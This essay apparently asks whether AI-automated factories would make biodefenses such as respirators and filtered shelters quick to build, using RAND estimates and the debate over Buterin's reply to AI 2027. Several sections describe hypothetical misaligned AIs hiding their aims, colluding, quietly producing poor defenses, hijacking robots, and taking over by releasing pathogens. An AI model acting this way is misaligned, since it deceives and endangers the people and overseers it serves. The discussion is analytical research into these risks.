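# Will AI-automated manufacturing and construction make physical defenses fast to build?

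## Physical defenses and what their lead times are made of

A physical defense is a protection against catastrophe that works only once somebody has made, delivered or installed objects. Examples include respirators, which are masks that seal against the face and filter the wearer's air, and buildings with a filtered air supply. Software, rules and knowledge protect people too, but copying them costs almost nothing. A government can publish an emergency rule to a whole country in an afternoon, but every mask has to be made and delivered. Biodefense, the protection of people against epidemics and biological weapons, offers clear examples because researchers have worked out how many objects a country would need.

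The lead time of a defense runs from the decision to have it until it protects the people who need it. Lead time differs from cost, because a buyer in a hurry can often pay for speed, and a cheap object can still take years to arrive if nobody orders it. It also differs from the time needed to invent the defense. Reusable rubber respirators already sell for $20 to $80, but the United States still has far too few for the workers who would need them in a severe pandemic.

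### Stages, latency and throughput

Somebody first has to decide on a defense and find the money. Engineers then settle a design and test it, and for safety equipment a regulator has to approve it. Factories need machines, molds, trained staff and components before they can start production. The defense then has to be delivered, or installed if it is part of a building. It needs upkeep for as long as it has to work, because filters age and seals fail. Some of these stages overlap. For example, a firm may order molds while the regulator is still examining its samples. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the earliest finishing date, so speeding up a step outside it does not bring that date forward.

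Latency is the wait before the first usable unit or building exists. Throughput is the number of units that producers make or install per month once work is running. If output is steady, the time to get N units is roughly

T = L + N / r,

where L is the latency and r the throughput. Real factories ramp up, so r grows over time, but the split is still useful. Faster machines raise r. They shorten L only where L consists of machine work, and often it consists of a budget cycle, or of a test that has to run its full length.

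### The RAND study

In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND asked whether the United States could withstand three severe biological threats using equipment that engineers already understand. They don't count vaccines and drugs as physical defenses, since a stockpiled drug will probably fail against a new pathogen.

In their "fast" scenario, an airborne disease spreads rapidly from person to person. In the "silent" scenario, a similar disease infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms. In the "saturating" scenario, a microbe multiplies outdoors until ordinary air is dangerous to breathe. That microbe could be a mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Every infection kills in all three scenarios.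 The researchers chose near-worst values to leave a safety margin, and they do not claim that such pathogens are biologically possible.

They assumed a near-worst disease but a near-ideal society. Authorities impose full controls right after the first death. Everyone stays home except the vital workers, who keep power, water, food and hospitals running. Nobody skips work out of fear, and an effective vaccine reaches the whole country 130 days after detection. The aim is to keep at least half of the vital workers healthy until then.

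Existing defenses fail this test. Patel and colleagues took a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate from China's Hubei province after the Wuhan lockdown, and counted the days from one infection to half of 16 million vital workers:

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days.

That is seven weeks too early for the vaccine, even assuming the first death comes almost immediately. Anyone who starts making masks on the day of the first infection therefore has less than 79 days to complete every remaining stage, and even less if an attacker infects many people at the start.

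In the silent scenario nobody imposes controls, cases double every 1.6 days, and half the population is infected by day 44. The remedy there is a detection system that sequences genetic material every day from airport wastewater and from 10,000 nasal swabs. The full report calculates about 90 billion short reads from the wastewater and 515 million longer ones from the swabs, at around $130 million a year for each system. (Its summary table has 145 billion and 16 million, so these quantities are loose.)

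RAND concludes that physical defenses against all three scenarios are plausible. This engineering finding assumes a society that decides at once and complies fully. Such a society has no decision stage and very little friction in delivery, so RAND's quantities show what a country would have to make, but not how long a real country would take to get it.

### Respirators for vital workers

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone face mask with replaceable filters. Its protection factor is the ratio of particles outside the mask to particles inside, so a factor of 100 means that 1% get through. *The Four Pillars*, a post outlining a biodefense plan that draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, puts disposable N95 masks at about 10 to 100 and elastomeric respirators at about 100 to more than 1,000. If the masks also filter exhaled air, the two wearers' factors multiply,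 so two people with factor-100 masks cut transmission between them 10,000-fold.

For a high-risk workplace in the fast scenario, the RAND team derived this requirement:

Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour.

Pᵢ is the protection factor for the air a healthy worker breathes in, Pₒ is the factor for the air an infected colleague breathes out, and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters or disinfection clear the room, in equivalent air changes per hour. The right-hand side is based on an infected person who sheds 10,000 live particles an hour, a disease that needs only one particle to infect, and a further factor of ten for crowding, breathing rate and hours worked. Tests by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that approves respirators, found an average protection factor of about 200 for some elastomeric models. If these filter equally well in both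 directions, one on each person gives a combined factor of 40,000, and the room then needs 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour. Doing this for 16 million workers in 4.8 billion cubic meters of workplace takes 10 million portable air filters as well as the masks.

The number of vital workers is uncertain. Patel and colleagues scaled up a government advisory council's 2007 estimate. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, ran simulations over a range of definitions and estimated 27 million, with a 90% interval from 14 to 48 million. *The Four Pillars* gives 12 to 45 million.

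| Estimate for the United States | Vital workers | Masks | Price per mask | Total | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, in a hurry | 16 million | 16 million | $50 | $800 million | within one year |
| Patel and colleagues, without hurry | 16 million | 16 million | $25 | $400 million | three to five years |
| *The Four Pillars*, cost illustration | 12–45 million | 40 million | $50 | $2 billion | no date |
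| *The Four Pillars*, target | 12–45 million | 30 million | under $17 (implied) | under $500 million | end of 2027 |
| Mulhall and colleagues | 27 million | 33 million | no price | no total | first three months of a pandemic |

The target price in *The Four Pillars* looks optimistic. It is less than half the $40 that the post's footnote quotes from one vendor, though the post also mentions overseas makers who claim to produce masks for under $5. The RAND air filters would add $1 billion if bought in a hurry or $500 million otherwise, and the RAND mask totals exclude storage and replacement. Even so, these sums are small for a national government. The post notes that its 40 million masks would cost less than one B-2 bomber.

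So money on this scale does not explain the delay, and the slow decision stage explains it much better. According to Haas (2022), a researcher at NIOSH's respirator laboratory, the laboratory recognized almost a decade earlier that a surge in demand for N95 masks could outrun supply, and began to study elastomeric respirators as an alternative. The federal emergency reserve, the Strategic National Stockpile, had no elastomeric respirators before COVID-19. It bought 375,000 in 2021, and *The Four Pillars* counts another 2.7 million that two federal departments bought in 2023 and 2024. More than ten years after the laboratory saw the problem, the government had bought about a fifth of the RAND quantity.

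Two accounts of federal priorities fit this record. In *Safety Equipment Industry Applauds Executive Action to Restructure Strategic National Stockpile*, the manufacturers' association ISEA complained that the government never significantly restocked the protective equipment it used up in the 2009 flu pandemic. ISEA's members sell such equipment, so they have an interest in making this complaint. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, cites rules that tie some federal biodefense resources mainly to pharmaceuticals.

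Mulhall and colleagues estimate that hospitals, the military and national reserves together hold 1.5 million sufficiently protective respirators, or 7.1 million if the stocks of manufacturers, shops and private workplaces are included. Their figure for the national reserve is based on the 2021 purchase and seems to leave out later ones. Even with 2.7 million added to correct for this, the larger total is less than a third of the 33 million they think necessary.

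Throughput is the constraint once elastomeric masks are ordered. Latency is close to zero because distributors keep them in stock. No public production figures exist, but Mulhall and colleagues infer that sales equal 17 to 33% of the market for disposable N95s, which is roughly $500 million a year. At $25 to $50 a mask, that is 1.7 to 6.6 million masks annually. At 300,000 a month, which is within this range, making 16 million masks would take 53 months. At ten times that rate, it would take a little over five. Patel and colleagues also doubt that the country could make 16 million in a year with its present factories, and they double the price as a rough allowance for building new capacity. Masks without an exhalation valve are scarcer still. Many models have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, and the RAND team knew of no major valveless model from before 2020.

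Problems with approval can halt the supply of respirators. *NIOSH approval of respirators alive and well after a close call*, in the workplace-safety publication ISHN, describes a period when the NIOSH laboratory could review applications but could not test respirators. Testing has since resumed, and one of the report's sources saw no delays in getting products to market. Respirators can also lose approval after they are bought. In March 2026 the maker of the ElastoMaskPro, the brand behind the $40 price above, gave up its approval for one N95 model. According to AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026), nobody may use, make or sell respirators that carry that approval number. A buyer who had stockpiled that model would have had to replace it.

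The most ambitious target is for delivery. *The Four Pillars* calls for most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours, though a reader commented on the post that the logistics looked extremely hard because a pandemic would strike everywhere at once. Even after delivery, a tight-fitting mask protects a worker only if it fits. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, notes that US employers must normally run a full respiratory program, with steps such as medical evaluations, before they hand out respirators. Regulators have relaxed these rules in past pandemics. *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends the simpler step of stocking models that already fit the workers.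 The RAND report suggests buying enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week.

Once built, the stockpile has to be replaced as it ages. In a later post in the same CDC series, Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz (2025) explain that a facepiece may have a shelf life of ten years and its filters only five. At those rates, keeping a permanent stock of 16 million masks takes 1.6 million new facepieces and 3.2 million new sets of filters every year, which is a fair share of today's apparent market. The shelf-life limit is partly legal. NIOSH found that 98% of a sample of stockpiled respirators, 5 to 12 years old, still met its performance requirements, but a respirator loses its approval for use at work once it passes its designated shelf life. During a public health emergency, regulators can make exceptions for health care.

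The decision has taken by far the longest of these stages, followed by factory capacity. Fitting and distribution would matter most if the masks had to go out during an outbreak.

### Shelters with filtered air

Masks are not enough in the saturating scenario, because people need somewhere to eat and sleep without them. The defense is a building at positive pressure, where fans push in filtered air to keep the pressure slightly above that outside, so air leaks outward through any gaps. All of the roughly 340 million people in the US would need such spaces, and vital workers would need heavy protection whenever they left them.

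Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 dangerous microbes per cubic meter over the first year. An unprotected person breathing about one cubic meter an hour would inhale nearly 10⁸ microbes over those 8,760 hours. If one microbe is enough to kill, shelter and equipment together need a protection factor of about 10⁸.

On paper, ordinary components reach it. The protection factor Z of a shelter is

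Z = (λ + S + K) / (S × (1 − E) + K),

where S is the supply of filtered air and K the inward leakage, both in air changes per hour, λ is the cleaning rate of filters inside the room, and E is the efficiency of the filters on the supply. Take two high-efficiency filters in series, each of which stops 99.99% of particles, with one air change per hour of supply, one of indoor cleaning and no leakage. Z is then 2 × 10⁸. An inner tent with its own filter, for eating and sleeping without a mask, multiplies this by another 20,000.

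If the leakage term K is a thousandth of an air change per hour instead of zero, the same formula gives a factor of about 2,000 for the outer building, roughly a hundred thousand times lower. In theory positive pressure keeps K at zero, but the RAND team lists wind, warm air rising through the building, and doors as possible reasons it might not in practice. Filters in series may also protect less than engineers assume when they multiply the filters' individual factors, since experiments at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested diminishing returns. A worker who spends 1,460 hours of the year outdoors would need equipment with a factor above 43 million. No filtering mask is likely to reach that, and the researchers had no performance data for the sealed suits that might.

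They knew of no structure that anyone had tested to this standard. Latency is therefore the first obstacle for shelters, and most of it comes from design and testing. The RAND sequence begins with a month of desk research on military shelters, some of whose specifications are classified, then a six-month research project costing tens of millions of dollars. Prototypes come only after that. The report doesn't estimate the price of the finished shelters, and any estimate would be a guess until a working prototype exists.

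The second obstacle is throughput, which for shelters, unlike masks, depends on installation as well as manufacturing. The version for the general population is a kit containing sealants, a ventilation unit that fits a door frame, and a tent for one room. Factories could make identical kits, but somebody would have to install them in more than 100 million homes with different walls, windows and drafts. Shelters also need more upkeep than stored masks. A shelter in use needs pressure sensors and particle counters running all the time, because its occupants may have no other protection if a fan stops.

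*The Four Pillars* proposes a much quicker route: a guidebook or AI assistant that would let a randomly chosen group of people retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials. The post estimates the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year and describes the end of 2027 as an achievable target. But the retrofit aims for a protection factor of 1,000 to 100,000, at least a thousand times lower than the RAND requirement. Which figure is right depends on how many microbes the air would carry and how many it takes to infect someone, and nobody can measure either for an organism that does not exist. Meeting the lower figure would take mostly knowledge and household materials, while meeting the RAND figure would take an engineered product and an enormous amount of installation work across the country.

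Will automated factories and robots shorten the stages that hold up masks and shelters? And will they do so before the catastrophe arrives?

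## The argument that automated industry will deliver defenses in time

The most direct argument that automated industry will deliver defenses in time comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about how superhuman AI might arrive and what it might do next, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and several colleagues published in April 2025. Three months later, Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepted the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. Buterin argued that a world with factories as fast as the scenario's could also protect itself quickly.

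### The scenario and the reply

In *AI 2027*, a fictional US company called OpenBrain has an AI far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. The AI is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those its developers intended, and it hides this from them. DeepCent, a Chinese company, also has a misaligned AI. The scenario has two endings, and Buterin replies to the one in which the United States races on instead of slowing down. In 2028 both governments open special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual permits don't apply. At first people do much of the building, while the AI instructs them in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. This stage, AI-directed human labor, needs no advanced robots. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity is used to build more factories, and the rest makes consumer goods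 and weapons.

The American and Chinese AIs then agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the public takes for a peace settlement. By 2030 its factories and solar panels are spreading over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 it spreads about a dozen engineered pathogens through the largest cities. They cause no symptoms until nearly the whole population carries them, when the AI sprays a chemical that makes them lethal. Drones then hunt down the few people left alive.

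Buterin objects that only one side in the scenario gets stronger. Its timeline has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet people in 2030 are about as easy to infect as they were in 2025. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. The lamps would kill airborne germs with ultraviolet light. The sensors would alert people to an infection within hours and detect genetic sequences from previously unknown viruses.

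He roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he rounds to a range of 10 to 20. He thinks a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. These factors are guesses, and the claim about measles holds only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction brings that to one or less, but a tenfold reduction leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading.

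Buterin's biological arguments also leave out two of the hardest cases, mirror bacteria (the organisms behind RAND's "saturating" scenario) and killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He expects neither to produce a sudden, clean victory for the attacker. But because he leaves them out, his argument mostly does not cover the shelters described above, which have the longest lead time of any defense discussed so far.

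He also does not advise waiting, and anyone who uses his reasoning to justify delay is taking it further than he does. He concedes that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, calls his arguments speculative, and wants much more effort to make the world less vulnerable.

### Five premises

As a case for waiting, the argument needs all of the following:

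1. Automated industry grows fast.
2. That growth shortens the delivery of the particular defenses people need.
3. Defenders have access to the automated factories and robots.
4. They choose to spend some of that capacity on defense.
5. The defenses are in place before the attack.

A reply to *AI 2027* can take the growth premise as given because the scenario includes it, but outside the scenario the premise needs evidence. Researchers can test the premises about growth, delivery and timing against production data, records of building projects and measurements of what AI systems can do. The premises about access and choice also rest on facts, but many of these depend on decisions people have yet to make, such as who will own the factories and what governments will order from them. History shows how people have tended to make such decisions, but they could decide differently.

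The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are not independent, however. Faster growth makes quick delivery more likely, but it also turns a small head start into a large one, which makes defenders less likely to have factories that match the attacker's.

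### Who controls the factories

Buterin's version of the access premise consists of three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone else's defenses and switch them off at once. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

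He thinks security may or may not be locally controlled, depending on whether governments develop their own systems or all buy from one supplier. He admits he is more optimistic about hacking than most specialists. If software developers have AI bug-finders as good as the attacker's, they can remove the flaws before they release the code. His chart of falling bug rates is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-written survey, but his reasoning does not depend on it. He proposes countering manipulation with personal AI assistants that are loyal to their users, given first to politicians and civil servants.

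Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI, one that has the aims its developers intended, could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his scenario, the leading AI companies spend 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors, and nearly all new technology then comes from AIs that share the same misaligned goals. Nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal AI assistants either.

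He added that a defender six months behind would probably lose anyway, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would feel better about several US companies within three months of one another, but at least one would need an aligned AI. He expects the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, answered in the same discussion that six months seems tolerable, since it takes years to roll out physical infrastructure on a large scale. How much a lag matters depends on the doubling time, here the time in which a stock of robots or factories grows to twice its size. Suppose two sides build up the same kind of industry at the same rate, and one starts later. The leader then outproduces the other by a factor of

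2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times the output of its rival if output doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly a year, and notes that a two-year head start would then mean four times the production.

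Davidson and Kokotajlo returned to the point in the online discussion of Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Davidson accepted that if AI software improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, six months would be an enormous gap, equivalent to about a million times more effective computing power. He still thought the laggard could catch up if software progress then leveled off while the industrial build-up had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the software progress and the build-up to overlap. He argued that at a hundred times the normal pace, a six-month lead amounts to fifty years of progress in military technology. This assumes that weapons production speeds up as much as research, which Davidson doubts. Their views were closer by the end. Davidson agreed that a leader who held more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six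 months could outgrow everyone else, and Kokotajlo called the industrial part of *AI 2027* an "extremely unconfident best guess".

Davidson has the stronger argument if output doubles about once a year, because a defender six months behind would still have about 70% of the leader's output. But his answer works only against an attacker who also has to wait for factories. Consensus-1 has to wait because it needs robots to keep its power plants and data centers running once the humans are dead. A terrorist group with a pathogen doesn't need robots, so whether automated industry would arrive before such an attack is a separate question.

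The calculation also assumes that both sides start with equal industries, which countries don't have. The Forethought essay estimates that a country would need more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else, and considers this plausible for the United States, though the spread of technology to other countries would make it harder. The company or country that leads in AI might not lead in factories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still come to dominate industry. Buterin hopes that new manufacturing methods will let people make defenses locally, without global supply chains. Binder's argument gives that hope some support, because he thinks an automated economy could start almost anywhere and the profits would tempt every government to allow one.

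Friendly ownership would not guarantee access either. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years of an industrial boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A health department that ordered air filters in those years would compete with robot makers for motors, electronics and installers. It could still get the filters by paying more or persuading the government to put its order first.

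An owner can also lose control of the machines. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an adversary or a misaligned AI could exploit a shared weakness to take over many robots, perhaps with a single software update. They see a greater risk for the United States because many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese. They recommend building robots for narrow tasks and designing them to be secure from the start. If a country relied on general-purpose robots to install its defenses, an attacker who hacked them could gain access to every building they worked in.

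### If the AIs cooperate

Buterin's second-strongest AI has to be on the defenders' side. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden worried that if several superhuman AIs exist and all are misaligned, they may join forces against humanity and share the gains. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs do this. More developers would improve the odds that somebody gets alignment right, but by less than one might hope. Abram Demski, another participant, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so if one AI turned out misaligned, the others probably would too.

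Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals only with each other. A single defector could expose the rest. Humans can also back their offers with courts and contracts, whereas an AI that plans to break the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Finnveden favored offering AIs deals with humans but didn't expect them to be reliable. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer the AIs a large share of future resources, even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. He also thought humans might be unable to judge which of several sufficiently advanced AIs was telling the truth.

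AIs on friendly terms with their owners could also do poor work. Demski noted that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AI, and that AIs planning a takeover could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a bad version of it. Davidson suggested that the company ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses, ask human experts for a separate list, and treat any glaring omission as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether the gaps meant anything. He conceded that this would change if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses. The danger seems smaller for physical defenses than for software, because an independent laboratory can measure how many particles get through a filter,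 whoever designed it. The choice of which threat to prepare for is much harder to check.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, starts with two American companies only a month behind the leader. A misaligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese AI again join forces, but a rival company has an aligned AI, and the conspirators estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They accept a deal that leaves humans the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe. So Kokotajlo's colleagues find it plausible that a close rival could prevent a takeover. But the scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and bargaining saves humanity in the scenario, while filters and shelters play no part.

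### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's preconditions were enough for what he called weak success, where the attacker fails to win with one sudden blow, but he thought they were not enough to stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that follows. In his example, France's power grid and networks withstand superhuman hacking, but France still has to defeat an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China. Finnveden read the precondition about local authority as an answer to this, since Consensus-1 might not command a single unified army. But he doubted that AI-run police forces could hold out against a national military.

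Buterin argues for a lower standard, saying that defenses that give an attack a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. To see why, suppose an AI values complete control at 1, its situation after a failed attack at 0, and its present situation at s. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than s. An AI that already has 90% of what it wants should attack only when it is more than 90% sure of winning, so defenses that lower its chances to 80% are enough to deter it.

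The scenario fits this logic, because Consensus-1 cares so much about reliable success that it waits unusually long to strike. But it uses the time to build more robots, which improves its chances, so defenses that deter it one year may not deter it the next unless they grow too. This kind of deterrence also fails against attackers with little to lose (s close to zero) and against people who want to kill as many others as possible and would count a partial success as a success.

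Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence would work at all on an AI outside human control. They mainly mean deterrence by threat of punishment, and they may well be right that an AI with copies of itself in many places would not fear retaliation. Buterin's version depends on the attack being likely to fail, so it assumes only that the AI compares its chances, which is a much weaker assumption than that it fears punishment.

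Kokotajlo also admitted that real events will probably be messier than *AI 2027*, perhaps a drawn-out war instead of a single strike. In such a war, masks and filtered buildings would keep people alive and working, but whether their side won would also depend on weapons.

### The same factories make weapons

Automated factories use general-purpose machines and parts. The robot arms, machine tools, electric motors and chips used to make air purifiers are also used to make drones. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, with no workers needed in the arms plants and ever fewer soldiers in the field. He adds that nothing about the machines themselves makes them produce artillery shells rather than dinner plates. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses its title to mean the rapid, compounding growth that begins once machines can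 make and run more machines without human labor. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technologies this growth makes possible. They also point out that faster growth could let a hostile AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it could gain power depend on controlling physical infrastructure.

It isn't obvious which side gains if both produce more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D, and examines what happens as both grow in the same proportion. If success depended only on the ratio of A to D, this growth would favor neither side. In the paper's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, proportional growth helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high ones.

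The reason is that an attacker with more resources gets better at exploiting gaps in a defense, but only until the defender has enough resources to close them all. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the German invasion of 1940 would have gone notably better for France.

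Filters against an infectious disease show a similar pattern. Take a disease that each patient passes on to three others, and suppose that filters cut transmission fourfold wherever they are installed, as Buterin guesses. If a share c of all transmission would take place in buildings that have filters, each patient infects

3 × (1 − 0.75c)

others. With c at 45% that is about 2.0, and the disease still spreads quickly. Doubling the coverage to 90% brings it to 0.98, and the outbreak shrinks. An attacker who doubles the amount of pathogen released gains much less. The outbreak merely starts one doubling ahead, which is worth about three and a half days at the Hubei growth rate that RAND used. Production on a large scale therefore favors the defender here, but only once the installers have reached most buildings. Until then the attacker can do great damage, and has hardly any need of factories,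 because the pathogen makes its own copies.

Drones are a harder case because every additional factory gives the attacker more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defense against drone swarms may also improve at high levels of investment, while missile defense probably will not. These conclusions come from models. In Ukraine, according to the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, both sides of the debate have found support for their views in more than three years of fighting. Cogan and Panda conclude in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense only if Taiwan's production can withstand disruption and its technology keeps pace with China's.

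So faster production for everyone doesn't by itself establish that defenders win. They do best against threats for which full coverage is possible and the attacker gains little from extra output. Airborne disease may meet both conditions, but a robot army does not.

### Whether anyone would build the defenses

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could use a global system of surveillance and force for its own ends. Kokotajlo shares the preference but doubts that there is always a choice. He notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it wouldn't be feasible to give everyone body armor. Cheap automated production might make that kind of protection feasible, but someone would still have to order it.

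Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, bluntly objected to the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI, though he had not yet read Buterin's post. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the next pandemic.

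Two examples are not enough to establish a rule, but the history of respirators supports the same conclusion, as does the experience of Generous and colleagues, who describe a "deep reluctance" to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize. Respirators fit the argument from automation especially badly because their price has not been the obstacle, so robots that made them ten times cheaper would change little. Automation might well change the decision to build shelters for the whole population, since their cost and the work of installing them could be real obstacles.

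Automation also creates a new reason to delay building defenses. When factories can double every year, a machine that spends this year building another machine leaves two to make filters next year, and the same reasoning applies the year after. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, and in *AI 2027* most new capacity is used to build more capacity. Sensors, lamps and filters would need only a small part of this output, but a country or company would have to set that part aside while its rivals reinvested theirs.

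Private buyers could not easily fill the gap. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare on their own, even if equipment were cheaper. In the filter example above, protecting 1% of transmission would reduce the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 2.98. The people who bought filters would be safer, but the outbreak would spread almost as fast.

The best reply on Buterin's behalf is that AI could speed up decisions as well as production. He says that large parts of government still run on pen and paper, and he expects the efficiency gains in the scenario to help with deployment too. An AI could draft the specifications, compare the bids and work out an installation schedule in a day. It could also make the danger clearer to officials who now find it abstract. For respirators, though, the specifications have existed for years and the products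 are in catalogs. An official with a budget still has to order them in quantity, and can already do so without waiting for automated factories.

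## How fast an automated industrial economy could grow

When a car maker opens a second factory today, it has to find a second workforce. Factories can't make workers, so a country that keeps adding machines soon has more of them than its people can run. Binder thinks this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. If robots and computers did all the work, factories could also produce the workforce for the next factories. Doubling the number of factories would then double the capacity added each year.

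Growth of this kind compounds like interest. If output grows continuously at a rate g per year, it doubles every

ln 2 ÷ g ≈ 0.69 ÷ g years.

An economy growing at 2 or 3% a year, which is normal for a rich country, takes decades to double, while one growing at a rate of 0.7 takes a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that a workforce that can expand with the economy restores increasing returns to scale. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output, and the larger economy can also pay for more research, which raises the output of each machine. Growth could then speed up.

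### AI-directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labor, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They expect it to begin after AI has taken over cognitive work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data to train on. They also expect it to be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

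In the first stage, an AI would do more than instruct individual workers, as it does in *AI 2027*. It could also redesign the processes of a whole factory and adjust the plan of a complicated project as hundreds of people carry it out. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

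which they round to about ten. The factor for individual workers rests partly on studies in which the best employees of a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor for firms reflects evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. The last factor assumes that many office workers move into physical jobs once AI does their old ones. All of this could happen before any robot factory exists.

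A tenfold gain looks too high. The factors overlap, since well-run firms attract good workers, and some top firms may owe their lead to better machines, which AI advice can't provide. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses US manufacturing figures in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to problems AI could fix, such as poor management. Ten times the output would also still require roughly ten times the materials and much more electricity.

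The estimate is more plausible for jobs where labor is the main constraint. Sealing and fitting out 100 million homes as shelters would be one such job, and even a threefold gain would save years. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that how soon the gain arrived would depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

People can only work so efficiently, so growth beyond this point needs machines that replace them. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they would reproduce the whole collection without any single robot having to copy itself. People would do a gradually shrinking share of the work. Many early robots might be humanoid, because existing tools and buildings suit human bodies, and more specialized machines would follow.

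Nanotechnology here means very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things replicate quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These organisms prove that physics allows fast self-copying, but nobody should plan a country's defenses around a fly-sized machine whose copies build air filters, because the organisms don't show that anyone could design one.

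### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

For the robot-factory stage, Davidson and Hadshar try two methods of estimating how long industrial equipment like today's would take to reproduce itself if AI controlled it. They call their work a rough research note.

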